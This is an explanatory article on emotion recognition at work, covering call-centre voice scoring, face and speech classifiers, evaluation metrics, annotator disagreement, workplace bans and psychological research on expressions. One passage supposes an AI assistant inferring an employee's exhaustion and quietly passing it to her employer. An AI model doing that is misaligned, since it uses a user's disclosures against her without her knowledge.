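# Emotion recognition by AI systems in the workplace and its regulation

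## What emotion recognition at work is

Emotion recognition is the use of a machine to assign an emotion or mood to a person from signals such as their face, voice, heartbeat or typed messages. The term applies whether or not the result is correct. Researchers and vendors also call it "emotion AI". *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), a study of research on emotion in speech, lists video, images, audio and text as the usual inputs. Employers have tried emotion recognition on job applicants, staff in meetings and staff who answer phones.

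The American insurer MetLife used emotion recognition at its call centre in Warwick, Rhode Island, which Kevin Roose of the New York Times visited in June 2019. Software from Cogito, a Boston company, analysed the voice of Conor Sprouls, a customer service representative, as he talked, and displayed cues in a small blue box in the corner of his screen. A speedometer appeared if he spoke too fast, and a coffee cup, the "energy cue", appeared if he sounded sleepy. An "empathy" cue compared his tone with the caller's and prompted him to match the caller's mood. Some of his colleagues struggled to make it go away. After every call, the program added up his notifications and put the total on a dashboard that his supervisor could open.

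That sequence has four steps, which most systems of this kind share. The signal is what the machine records, in this case a voice. MIT News described an earlier Cogito product that tracked long pauses, interruptions, vocal strain and speed. The label is the category the software assigns to the signal, such as "angry" or "low energy". The score combines many labels into a number beside a worker's name. The decision is what somebody does with that number. At MetLife, according to Magzter's *Need to Make a Decision?*, managers could look through the scores to see who on the team might need to improve. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi (*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, 2026) that sentiment analysis scores in British call centres can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40 per cent.

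An error at one step affects the steps that follow. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), an interview study in a call centre, one agent complained that the company's tool judged by volume alone and often flagged a normal speaking voice as a bad attitude. The tool was labelling the customer, but if it had labelled the agent this way, her supervisor would have seen a poor score with no sign that it was based on loudness. Correct labels can also produce an unfair score, since an agent who handles cancellations all day will have more tense calls than a colleague who books appointments.

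### Emotion, mood and affect

Psychologists have not agreed on what an emotion is, which makes it harder to build a system that recognises one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science starts from a textbook definition, in which an emotion is an immediate positive or negative response to a thought or to something in the surroundings. It has a bodily part (the heart speeds up), a behavioural part (a scowl, a raised voice) and a conscious feeling. A mood is more diffuse, lasts longer and has no obvious trigger. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual of 1980 compared emotions to weather and moods to climate. Many researchers use "affect" as the umbrella term for both, and nearly all of them agree that every affect has valence, meaning that it feels pleasant or unpleasant.

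Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, proposes a simpler scheme. It starts with "core affect", the raw feeling a person has at any given moment, which Russell places as a point on a map with two axes. One axis is valence, or how pleasant the feeling is, and the other is arousal, which runs from sleep through alertness to frenzy. He compares core affect to felt body temperature, since people can notice that they are hot without knowing why. He defines a mood as core affect that persists without being about anything in particular. Fear also requires the person to attribute the feeling to an object, which in Russell's example is a bear that steps into Alice's path in the woods. *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition*, a review of research with body-worn sensors, uses Russell's account of affect for its working definitions but acknowledges that precise ones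 are still hard to give.

A call-centre system can detect behaviour and, with a wearable sensor, some of the bodily change, but it has to infer the feeling. It usually can't tell what the emotion is about either. An agent's voice may go flat because of the caller or because her child is ill at home, and the system will give both the same label. When a month of these labels is combined into a score, the score seems to describe her mood, or even her temperament, more than any emotion she had on a particular call.

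### Smiles, fatigue and identity

Several related technologies use the same cameras and microphones without inferring anyone's emotions. Software that reports happiness, rather than just a smile, has inferred an emotion from a facial movement. Some years ago, an executive at the office-sharing company WeWork suggested using cameras to track moods in its buildings. According to the Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), a prototype existed, and an uncomfortable smile was enough to get a high score. The prototype detected smiles well enough, but WeWork misinterpreted what they meant.

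Burger King's headsets are a less obvious case. The chain has been testing them in 500 American restaurants, with a voice assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that the system can track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and pass this on to managers. The company calls it a coaching tool and denies that it scores individuals. Counting words is not emotion recognition, because a furious employee can say "thank you" as often as a cheerful one. It would become emotion recognition if a manager or the software used the count to infer how the employee felt.

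Physical states are harder to separate from emotions. The European Union's AI Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that a system that detects a tired pilot or driver to prevent an accident therefore falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The distinction is less clear in psychology. Russell's map includes both "fatigued" and "drowsy", and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists tiredness as an edge case that some schemes count as affect but not as emotion. Cogito's coffee cup is similarly ambiguous, since a supervisor could read it as a note that Sprouls needs a break or as a complaint about his attitude.

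Face recognition establishes who somebody is. The California Legislature's *AB 1883* analysis summarises an early draft of the state's workplace surveillance bill, which defined face recognition as technology that analyses facial features to identify, verify or track a worker. Emotion recognition can work without identifying anyone. A shop could count gloomy faces in a crowd without learning whose they were. At work, however, the person's identity is nearly always known, for example because a call-centre agent has logged in to take the call.

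### From attitude surveys to bans

Employers tried to find out how their staff felt long before they had software for it. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) traces the practice to the 1920s, when firms began using surveys and interviews to learn about feelings that workers kept to themselves. Personality tests were common by the 1960s, and by the late 1970s many employers were using lie detectors, including voice stress analysers. A 1988 federal law stopped most private American employers from using lie detectors. iOCO, a Johannesburg company that resells voice analysis, says in its press release *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026) that its technology grew out of an investigation tool of the 1990s. The company now offers it to call centres to measure the emotional state of agents and customers.

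The American psychologist Paul Ekman held that all people share six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In 1978 he and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of facial movements that trained observers can use to record what a face did. A short, fixed list of emotions is easy to program with, and The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* reports that many products still use Ekman's, although other researchers have disputed his theory for decades. The engineering field is named after *Affective Computing*, a 1997 book by Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

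Commercial products followed in the 2010s. Apple bought Emotient, which TMCnet describes as having used AI to read emotions from faces. Cogito claimed 20,000 users by 2019. MetLife, which had put Cogito's software on the screens of 1,500 call-centre employees, credited it with a 13 per cent rise in customer satisfaction. Sipior, Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, write that worry about stress, burnout and productivity among people working from home during the pandemic accelerated adoption. Jeffrey Stanton, who studies employee monitoring at Syracuse University, told an Irish Times columnist that remote work had made people more used to being watched.

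Nobody seems to have a good count of how many employers use these tools. Roemmich and colleagues cite an industry forecast that half of American employers would be monitoring staff's mental wellbeing in this way by 2024. The products now cover more than telephone calls. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* lists MorphCast, which analyses the emotions of people in a video meeting, and Aware, which monitors chats on the messaging service Slack for "sentiment and toxicity". Large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, have made the labelling cheaper. Gangopadhyay (2026), in *Real-Time Mitigation of Negative Emotion in Customer Care Calls*, used such a model to label training data for much smaller models, which then matched the large one and could run during a live call.

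Since 2 February 2025, the EU has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) records that a California bill against AI surveillance tools that recognise employees' emotional states became law on 30 September 2026. The United States has no federal ban.

### Why work is a special case

An employee who objects to a camera at work risks her pay and perhaps her job, whereas a shopper can go to another shop. Roemmich and colleagues argue that American workers have so little bargaining power that they may be unable to consent meaningfully to the collection of emotion data, or to protest against it, even when they know about it. Only six of the 15 workers they interviewed were aware of having been subject to emotion AI at work. Nazanin Andalibi, one of the three researchers, later wrote in The Conversation about a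 survey of nearly 400 people, in which one respondent called any consent by employees "largely illusory". Some respondents said they would refuse to work for an employer that used the technology, but Andalibi points out that many people cannot afford to refuse.

MetLife's software had this imbalance built in. If Sprouls minimised the Cogito window, the program notified his supervisor. Christopher Smith, then MetLife's head of global operations, said approvingly of the software, "It actually changes people's behavior without them knowing about it."

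A reasonable reply to these concerns is that service work already involves being judged on one's manner. For decades, call-centre supervisors judged warmth by ear from a handful of randomly chosen calls, which Sprouls said tended to be unusually easy or unusually difficult, whereas software covers every call. Sprouls and many of his colleagues thought of Cogito as a personal job coach, and Roose found nothing worse than mild annoyance among the staff he met.

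A worker can ask a supervisor what she did wrong on a call and expect some sort of answer, but Pannini and Benassi found that workers could not see the criteria behind their scores and that many managers had only a limited grasp of how the algorithms worked. At some call centres, agents could ask a manager to review a bad score, while at others a review was hard to get. The interviewees were union representatives at eight call centres, who are not neutral on the subject, and the 40 per cent figure for pay comes from them, not from payroll records. Still, the interviews suggest that workers are less resentful where a manager can overrule the system, so they seem to care about being able to contest a score as well as about its accuracy.

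### Reading customers, and reading users

Much of the emotion recognition software used on work calls analyzes the customer's voice. iOCO's product, for example, shows the agent a small display of the client's emotions while the client is speaking. Callers may not know this. Santa Clara University's *Sentio Ergo Sum* notes that they learn about the monitoring and recording but not about the analysis of their voices. Unlike workers, however, callers do not depend on the company for a living and can hang up. The EU's ban does not cover customers, but employers who monitor customers need safeguards so that the system does not also pick up workers' emotions.

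In practice, it is difficult to separate reading customers' emotions from reading workers' emotions. Cogito's empathy cue compares the agent's voice with the customer's. Even a score based entirely on customers' moods would still be a judgement on the agent who took the calls. The agents in the 2025 interview study mostly ignored the labels that their tool put on customers and relied on what they heard themselves. An agent can't ignore a label about herself in the same way once it has reached the dashboard.

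General-purpose AI assistants, which converse with people and carry out tasks for them, do not fit this division between workers and customers. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how language software predicts the emotional tone of a text from its words, sentence structure and context. An assistant processes all three in every exchange. It registers a user's frustration at least in the sense that it answers an exasperated message differently from a calm one, even though nobody bought it to recognise emotions and no supervisor receives a score.

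The inferences made by MetLife's software serve the employer, which chose the system and paid for it. An assistant has several principals, meaning parties whose instructions or interests it should serve: the company that developed it, the employer that deploys it and the person typing. Suppose an employee tells the company's assistant that she cannot face another week of work. If the assistant infers that she is exhausted, it might shorten her task list or help her employer decide who is coping, and she would have little means of telling which.

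## How a system turns a face, voice or text into an emotion label

An emotion recognition system turns its input into numbers and compares them with examples that people have labelled. The early steps differ for faces, voices, body signals and text, but the last step is much the same. The software picks a category, such as "angry", or a position on the scales of valence and arousal.

### Faces

*OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents an open toolkit that covers the whole process for faces. The software finds the face in the picture and marks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, using either 68 points on the flat image or a three-dimensional mesh of 468 points. It then uses these points to rotate, scale and crop the picture so that every face has the same size and position in the next step.

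Some systems then measure facial movements using Ekman and Friesen's Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression into numbered "action units". Unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips and unit 4 lowers the brow. A single unit is rarely enough to identify an emotion. *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR* (Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) lists a lowered brow as typical of anger, sadness and fear.

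In other systems, a neural network derives its own features from the pixels instead of identifying named facial movements. Engineers used to design features by hand, for instance by counting the directions of edges in each patch of the image. Now they usually take a network already trained on many faces for another purpose, often face recognition, and train it further on faces with emotion labels. This is more accurate, but nobody can describe the features in words, so a worker can't dispute them as she could dispute a claim that she lowered her brow.

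The toolkit assigns one of eight expressions to a still image or one of eleven to a two-second clip, and can also score a face from −1 to 1 for valence and arousal. None of this needs much computing power. Wu and colleagues' largest model for still images has 305 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and averaged 76.5 per cent accuracy, while one with 4.2 million, small enough to run on an office laptop, averaged 75.9 per cent.

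### Voices

The traditional method for speech cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures pitch, energy (roughly, loudness) and timing, including speaking speed and the length of pauses. The software summarises the slices, for example as the average and range of pitch in a sentence, and passes the summary to a classifier. The weakness of energy as a measure is that someone with a loud voice has high energy on every call. The call-centre agent who complained that her company's tool judged by volume had run into this problem.

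Newer systems use a speech encoder, such as WavLM or HuBERT. This is a large neural network that developers first train on unlabelled speech by hiding stretches of sound and having the network predict them. The encoder turns each slice of sound into a long list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the version of WavLM that *MSF-SER* (2025) uses, which carry information about both words and tone. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) averaged the lists over a whole clip and trained one small output layer for valence and another for arousal. Averaging dilutes brief changes in the voice, since one second of shouting in a twelve-second clip makes up only about a twelfth of the average.

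### Bodies and text

A heart-rate sensor times the gaps between beats, and software uses them to compute heart rate and how much the gaps vary. A skin-conductance sensor detects the sweat that comes with arousal. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and software measures the strength of rhythms such as alpha waves. Nierula and colleagues point out that such signals give some information about the valence and arousal of an experience but none about how the person expresses it.

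All of these signals are noisy and need cleaning. Nierula and colleagues, for example, recorded the electrical activity of facial muscles in 20 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. They removed the 50-hertz mains hum, kept the frequencies between 100 and 400 hertz, measured the strength of the remaining signal in quarter-second bins, and rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1.

For text, a sentiment classifier sorts messages into positive, negative and neutral, while an emotion classifier uses finer labels such as "fear". Early classifiers counted words from a list. Current ones use a language encoder such as RoBERTa, which represents each word according to the words around it, so that "great" in "great, another outage" need not count as praise. On phone calls the text comes from speech recognition, so the classifier treats misheard words as if the speaker had said them. A general-purpose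 language model can also produce emotion labels directly from a written instruction.

### Combining the inputs

A system can join two inputs early, before any analysis, or late, after a separate network has processed each one. Nierula and colleagues joined images of the lower face and muscle signals late. The images alone scored 41, the muscle signals alone 43 and the two together 51 on the F1 score (explained below), where 100 is perfect. They tested only two people, so the exact gap is unreliable.

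*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) combines sound and words at several layers of the network. When the researchers combined them only at the end instead, the score fell by 6.3 per cent in relative terms. The full system has 14 such models and a final layer that learned how much weight to give each model for each emotion.

El-Tawil and colleagues used three speech collections to compare models that processed the sound with models that processed the transcript. The sound models estimated arousal far better in all three. For valence, the transcript models did as well or better in one collection and slightly worse in the other two. A product that analyses only tone of voice may therefore detect that an agent is worked up but confuse delight with anger.

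### From numbers to a label

Suppose a network has processed a clip and produced raw scores of 2 for "angry", 1 for "neutral" and 0 for "sad". The softmax function turns raw scores $z$ into shares that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the shares are 0.67 for angry, 0.24 for neutral and 0.09 for sad, and the software reports "angry", perhaps with "67% confidence". At best, that figure estimates the probability that an annotator would choose the label. Because the shares always add up to one, the software divides even a yawn or a cough among the available emotions unless the developers have added a category for it.

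During training, the developers compare these shares with the label that people gave the clip. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_k y_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share for category $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the rest. The penalty is $-\ln 0.67$, or about 0.4, if the label was "angry", and about 2.4 if it was "sad". Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty over all clips.

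Some systems can assign several emotions to the same input. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), a competition on detecting emotions in text in many languages, had a track for this. The usual method scores each emotion separately between 0 and 1, so a message can be labelled both angry and sad. For valence and arousal, the system outputs a number instead of a category. The last layer computes this number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results.

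### Where the training labels come from

The simplest way to get labelled examples is to hire actors. CREMA-D has 91 actors performing six emotions, RAVDESS has 24 performing eight, and TESS has 2,800 recordings by two actresses. *AudioFM* (2026) uses all three as tests. For CREMA-D and RAVDESS, it keeps the test actors out of the training data. TESS has too few speakers to split that way, so a good score on it shows only that a system can handle new words in voices it has already processed. An acted clip's label is certain in one sense, because the actor was told what to perform.

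Other collections take existing material and pay people to judge it. One release of MSP-Podcast contains 151,654 short podcast clips. According to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), annotators choose an emotion and rate arousal, valence and dominance (how weak or strong the speaker sounds) on seven-point scales. A vote decides the emotion, and the ratings are averaged. *Faces or Models?* (2026) reports that around 40 annotators labelled each image in RAF-DB, a collection of face photographs from the internet.

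The third source is the person in the recording. In the MuSE collection, speakers rated their own valence and arousal after each monologue. In IEMOCAP, a collection of conversations between actors, some of the actors rated themselves after watching the recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues know of no other audio collections with self-reports on these scales. Most systems therefore train on the impressions of strangers, which often differ from what speakers report.

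### How disagreement becomes one label

Suppose five people listen to a clip, and two label it "angry", one "neutral", one "sad" and one "contempt". Under a majority rule, the clip is excluded from the data because no label has more than half the votes. Under a plurality rule, it is labelled "angry", although three people chose other labels. A "soft" label records all the votes, as 0.4 for "angry" and 0.2 for each of the others.

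*Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports that annotators reached no agreed label for 19.4 per cent of clips in the MSP-Podcast dataset and 25 per cent in the IEMOCAP dataset. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.23 for MSP-Podcast and 0.48 for IEMOCAP.

Developers handle disagreement among annotators in different ways. One team in a 2024 contest scored each annotator by how often they had sided with the consensus, then used these scores to label clips that had no label (*MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024*, 2024). This makes more clips usable, but it gives most weight to the annotators who usually agree with the others. Chou (2025), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, argues that minority votes are information about how people perceive emotion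 and that developers should keep all of them for both training and testing. Across four English collections, systems that he trained this way beat those trained under majority and plurality rules. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues got a similar result. Replacing soft labels with single ones lowered their models' score by 8.2 per cent, more than any other change they tried.

For anyone buying such a system, how it is tested matters more. The test set for the 2025 contest on podcast speech left out clips on which annotators had not agreed, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). A call-centre product has to label every clip or abstain, but the published scores cover only clips on which annotators agreed.

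### How researchers score a system

Accuracy is the share of clips that get the right label, and it can be very misleading when most clips show the same emotion. If 90 of 100 call-centre clips are neutral and 10 are angry, a program that labels every clip neutral is 90 per cent accurate but never detects anger.

Recall is the share of the clips in a category that the system finds. Unweighted average recall takes the recall of each of the $K$ categories and gives them equal weight:

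$$\mathrm{UAR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FN_k}$$

$TP_k$ counts the clips of category $k$ that the system labels correctly, and $FN_k$ counts the ones it misses. The lazy program has a recall of 1 for neutral and 0 for angry, so its UAR is 0.5, the same as guessing between two categories. Some papers report weighted average recall, which weights each category by its size and equals accuracy.

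Recall ignores false alarms. Precision is the share of the clips given a label that deserve it, and the F1 score combines it with recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The program's F1 is 0.95 for neutral and 0 for angry, so its macro-F1, the plain average of the two, is 0.47. If a vendor advertises 90 per cent accuracy without stating the mix of emotions in the test, its product could be no better than this program.

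For valence and arousal the standard measure is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

Here $x$ stands for the system's ratings, $y$ for the annotators' ratings, $\mu$ for a mean, $\sigma^2$ for a variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ for the covariance. The covariance is large when the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A CCC of 1 means the ratings are identical, and a CCC of 0 means they are uncorrelated.

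Suppose annotators rate the valence of three clips as 2, 4 and 6, and a system rates them 3, 4 and 5. Both means are 4. The variances are 8/3 for the annotators and 2/3 for the system, and the covariance is 4/3, so the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is (8/3) ÷ (10/3) = 0.8. The ordinary correlation is 1 because it ignores the system's narrower range. If the system rates every clip two points higher, at 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is still 1, but the squared difference of the means adds 4 to the denominator and the CCC falls to 0.36. That kind of offset would directly affect the results of an employer who compares workers with a fixed threshold.

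### Current results

*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) collects the published scores of face systems. The table lists some of them alongside recent results from the other work described here.

| Dataset | Material | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | Web photographs, 7 labels | Accuracy | 93.2% | Wu and colleagues |
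| AffectNet | Web photographs, 8 labels | Accuracy | 63.7% | Wu and colleagues |
| MMI, Oulu-CASIA | Laboratory video, 6 labels | Accuracy | 92.5% on each | Georgiou and colleagues |
| FERV39k | Video from varied scenes, 7 labels | Accuracy | 54.1% | Wu and colleagues |
| DFEW | Video with sound, 7 labels | Accuracy | 77.5% | Georgiou and colleagues |
| SEWA | Video, valence and arousal | CCC | 0.74 | Wu and colleagues |
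| MSP-Podcast, 2025 contest | Speech, 8 labels | Macro-F1 | 0.43 | Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues |
| MSP-Podcast | Speech, valence and arousal | CCC | Valence 0.60, arousal 0.65 | El-Tawil and colleagues |

The gap between RAF-DB and AffectNet has a lot to do with the labels. Researchers who use RAF-DB mostly take the 15,339 images labelled with a single basic emotion, about half of the collection. In AffectNet, according to Georgiou and colleagues, two annotators agreed on only 60.7 per cent of the images that both had labelled. The best accuracies on AffectNet in their survey are around 68 per cent, and *ExpressNet-MoE* (2025) reports 74.8 per cent on seven labels. A model that matches the official label more often than a second person does may have learned the annotators' habits.

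Speech is harder. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on spontaneous speech that drew 93 research teams. The test had 3,200 clips spread evenly over eight emotions (*MATER*, 2025), so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The winners, Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues, were right 43.2 per cent of the time. That is far above chance but still wrong on more than half of the clips, all of which had an agreed label.

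Human ratings are an imperfect standard too, because annotators disagree. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) compared one annotator's ratings of the IEMOCAP dataset with another's and found a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.69 for valence, but only 0.41 on average over valence, arousal and dominance. Systems can score higher because researchers test them against the average of several annotators' ratings, which is more stable than any one person's.

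### Posed recordings and new datasets

Laboratory recordings make a system look more accurate than it is in varied conditions. The 92.5 per cent accuracy in the table comes from video shot under controlled conditions, and the best accuracy on clips from varied scenes is much lower. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) notes that developers build and test most speech systems on clean, controlled recordings, often of actors.

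El-Tawil and colleagues trained a WavLM model on podcasts and tested it against the ratings that MuSE speakers gave themselves. Its concordance correlation coefficient for valence was 0.26, but fell to 0.04 after further training on the actors of IEMOCAP. They attributed the drop to the acting. One of their two text models improved slightly after the same training, so the drop may be due mostly to how actors sound.

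Nearly all published scores come from testing a system on the same collection that supplied its training data. This is true of 184 of the 185 scores in the main results tables of the survey by Georgiou and colleagues. Among the exceptions they gathered separately, one face model scored 92.2 per cent on RAF-DB after training on that collection, but 76.2 per cent after training on AffectNet. The same model scored 66.4 per cent on AffectNet after training on that collection, but 47.6 per cent after training on RAF-DB.

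Speech models also do worse on recordings from other datasets. El-Tawil and colleagues' WavLM model predicted annotators' valence ratings with a CCC of 0.60 on new podcast clips, 0.45 on IEMOCAP and 0.42 on MuSE. *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (2025) compared a range of encoders across datasets and found that some transfer far better than others.

Wu and colleagues offer their toolkit as a remedy because they trained it on many collections at once. It beat every other open toolkit on all five sets of still faces. On SFEW, a set of film stills, it reached 62.4 per cent, while OpenFace 3.0, which was trained on AffectNet, reached 34.4 per cent. But Wu and colleagues had trained their toolkit on other images from each of the five sets, and the other toolkits mostly had not been trained on those sets. The comparison shows that broad training data helps on the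 collections it includes, but it did not test the toolkit on images from a new source, such as a camera in a new office.

### Where the chain breaks

Anything that covers part of the face removes information the system could use. When Nierula and colleagues ran OpenFace 3.0 on people in virtual-reality headsets, which hide the eyes and brows, it identified seven emotions with about 16 per cent accuracy, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Masks, hands and thick-framed glasses hide less of the face but also remove information. *Rethinking Occlusion in FER* (2025) introduces a set of several thousand partly covered faces for training and testing.

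Camera angle causes problems at the alignment step, where software can straighten a tilted head but can't recover the side of a face that has turned away from the camera. A worker with two monitors spends much of the day in half profile. Among the other problems, Georgiou and colleagues name uneven light, motion blur and low resolution.

A change of microphone alters the quantities that a voice system measures. Phone lines cut off the higher frequencies, and many headsets adjust the volume automatically, which reduces differences in loudness. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) describes a dataset in which 200 actors recorded some sessions in a studio and others over Zoom. The researchers left the Zoom sessions out of training to test how models cope with a different recording channel.

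A speaker's accent can cause errors in both text and voice classification. Speech recognition makes more mistakes on accents that are rare in its training data, so the text classifier receives the wrong words. Accents and languages also differ in their ordinary melody and pace, and a voice classifier trained on one group's speech may label another group's neutral voice as emotional. MSP-Podcast, the largest collection discussed here, is entirely in English.

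It is usually unclear how well a system works across skin tones, races and ages, because the test data doesn't record these traits. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the face classifier from an art installation whose film changes with the viewer's expression, and assessed it against a catalogue of quality criteria. At first they couldn't test its fairness because the data had too little information on race and age. They then used software to estimate these traits from photographs, and reported that an improved system was more accurate, and fair across groups. The approach is practical, though any mistakes in the estimates carry over into the fairness test. *Faces or Models?* notes that the developers of RAF-DB and AffectNet did not balance either collection by age.

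### From one clip to a whole shift

When the software combines a long day of labels into one score, only random errors in the labels cancel out, and only up to a point. El-Tawil and colleagues compared labels for short segments with labels averaged over a two-minute monologue. For one of their text models, averaging raised the CCC with speakers' own valence ratings from 0.19 to 0.28. For arousal, averaging barely helped, and the CCC stayed below 0.1.

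Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel. Let $\pi$ be the true share of angry clips in a shift, $r$ the recall for anger and $f$ the rate at which the system mistakes other clips for angry ones. The share that it labels angry is then

$$r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Suppose an agent's shift yields 1,000 clips, 20 of which annotators would call angry. With a recall of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the system flags 12 of those 20 and 98 of the others, so the dashboard shows 110 angry clips. Her colleague is angry just as often, but his louder voice or cheaper headset raises his false-alarm rate to 15 per cent, so the dashboard shows 159 for him. Adding more shifts makes this gap steadier, so it looks more like a real difference in how often the two are angry.

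Training can make a system detect rare emotions too often. To do well on those emotions, Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained their models on batches with equal numbers of each emotion, which suited a contest whose test set was balanced in the same way. But most speech at work is neutral, so a system trained on batches in which one clip in eight is angry will detect too much anger in a call centre unless somebody corrects for the real proportions.

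Clips from the same shift are not independent. Wen and colleagues found that using a speaker's previous rating as the prediction for the next one gave a concordance correlation coefficient of 0.63, well ahead of the models they trained to forecast it from sound and text. If emotions persist from one turn to the next, and the headset and the speaker's voice stay the same all day, then 1,000 clips provide much less evidence than 1,000 unrelated clips would. A score based on them can look precise to a supervisor but mostly reflect the agent's voice, her equipment and the calls she happened to get.

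## Whether the label shows what a person feels

Developers train and test nearly all of these systems on strangers' impressions of what people feel. The label "angry" is therefore at best a prediction of what most people would say about the clip. The supervisor who reads the dashboard takes it to mean that the agent was angry, which is a different claim and needs its own evidence. Psychologists have been collecting that evidence for decades and still disagree about how to interpret it.

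### Two theories of expression

According to basic emotion theory, which Paul Ekman did most to establish, people evolved a small set of emotions, each with a characteristic expression that is largely the same everywhere. Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) report that the theory's proponents agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. The typical angry face has lowered brows, wide eyes and tight lips. An angry person may add or omit a movement, but a recognisable core remains. If she smiles instead, proponents look for something that interfered, such as an effort to hide the anger or a social rule about who may show it to whom.

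According to psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain puts together each episode of anger from the state of the body, the situation and what the person has learned about anger. These episodes share no common core, and facial expressions vary with the situation. Someone may scowl while arguing with a neighbour, then smile at a rude customer while feeling just as angry. Barrett considers the smile as much an expression of anger as the scowl.

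If Ekman is right, companies that sell the software should be able to detect the emotion with better cameras and some correction for concealment. But a better camera won't help if Barrett is right that the face alone does not contain enough information.

Basic emotion theorists and their critics disagree less than popular accounts suggest. In *Debate*, a 2015 exchange with two critics, Keltner and Cordaro defended basic emotion theory but accepted that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and put more weight on voice, gaze, posture and touch. They have since written that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial movements and every experience of an emotion. The two sides still disagree about how much expressions vary and whether there is a common core beneath the variation. Most products rely on a cruder idea than either theory, that a scowl means anger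 and a smile means happiness. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, note that the makers of several automatic tools took the match between faces and feelings for granted.

### What the 2019 review found

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) tested the idea that people's facial expressions show what they feel. The five researchers reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The papers they fault include some by two of the five, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, who had shown people posed faces and called the task recognising emotion.

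How reliably an app can infer sadness from a frown depends on how likely a person is to be sad when she is frowning. Experiments mostly measure the reverse, how likely people are to frown when they are sad, and the two probabilities can differ a great deal.

The review sets four conditions for inferring an emotion from an expression. Reliability is how often the expression appears when the person has the emotion. Specificity is how far it appears only with that emotion. Generalisability is whether both hold across people, cultures and situations. Validity is whether the person was in the state that the researchers had in mind. The review grades these rates on a scale from earlier work, on which 70 to 90 per cent counts as strong evidence, 40 to 69 as moderate and 20 to 39 as weak.

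In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or stage an event that should provoke an emotion, ask them how they feel and code their facial movements. The review's main figures come from a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People made the predicted face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 35 per cent for any single emotion. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.31, which is better than chance but weak on the review's scale.

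Expressions matched feelings no better outside the laboratory. A Duchenne smile raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and many people take it as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters in one study, and 25 of 119 in another, produced one. Contact with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Another study filmed families at home over four days. During quarrels and similar moments, the children raised their voices 42 per cent of the time and scowled 16 per cent of the time.

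The evidence on specificity is thinner, because most studies do not report how often a face appears without the emotion. The available evidence suggests that specificity is poor. When researchers restrained the arms of one-year-olds to make them angry, 24 per cent of the children made the supposed anger face and 54 per cent made the supposed surprise face. Adults can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* re-examines the studies that other psychologists had cited as evidence that this smile shows pleasure, and concludes that no single one of them links it to felt pleasure alone.

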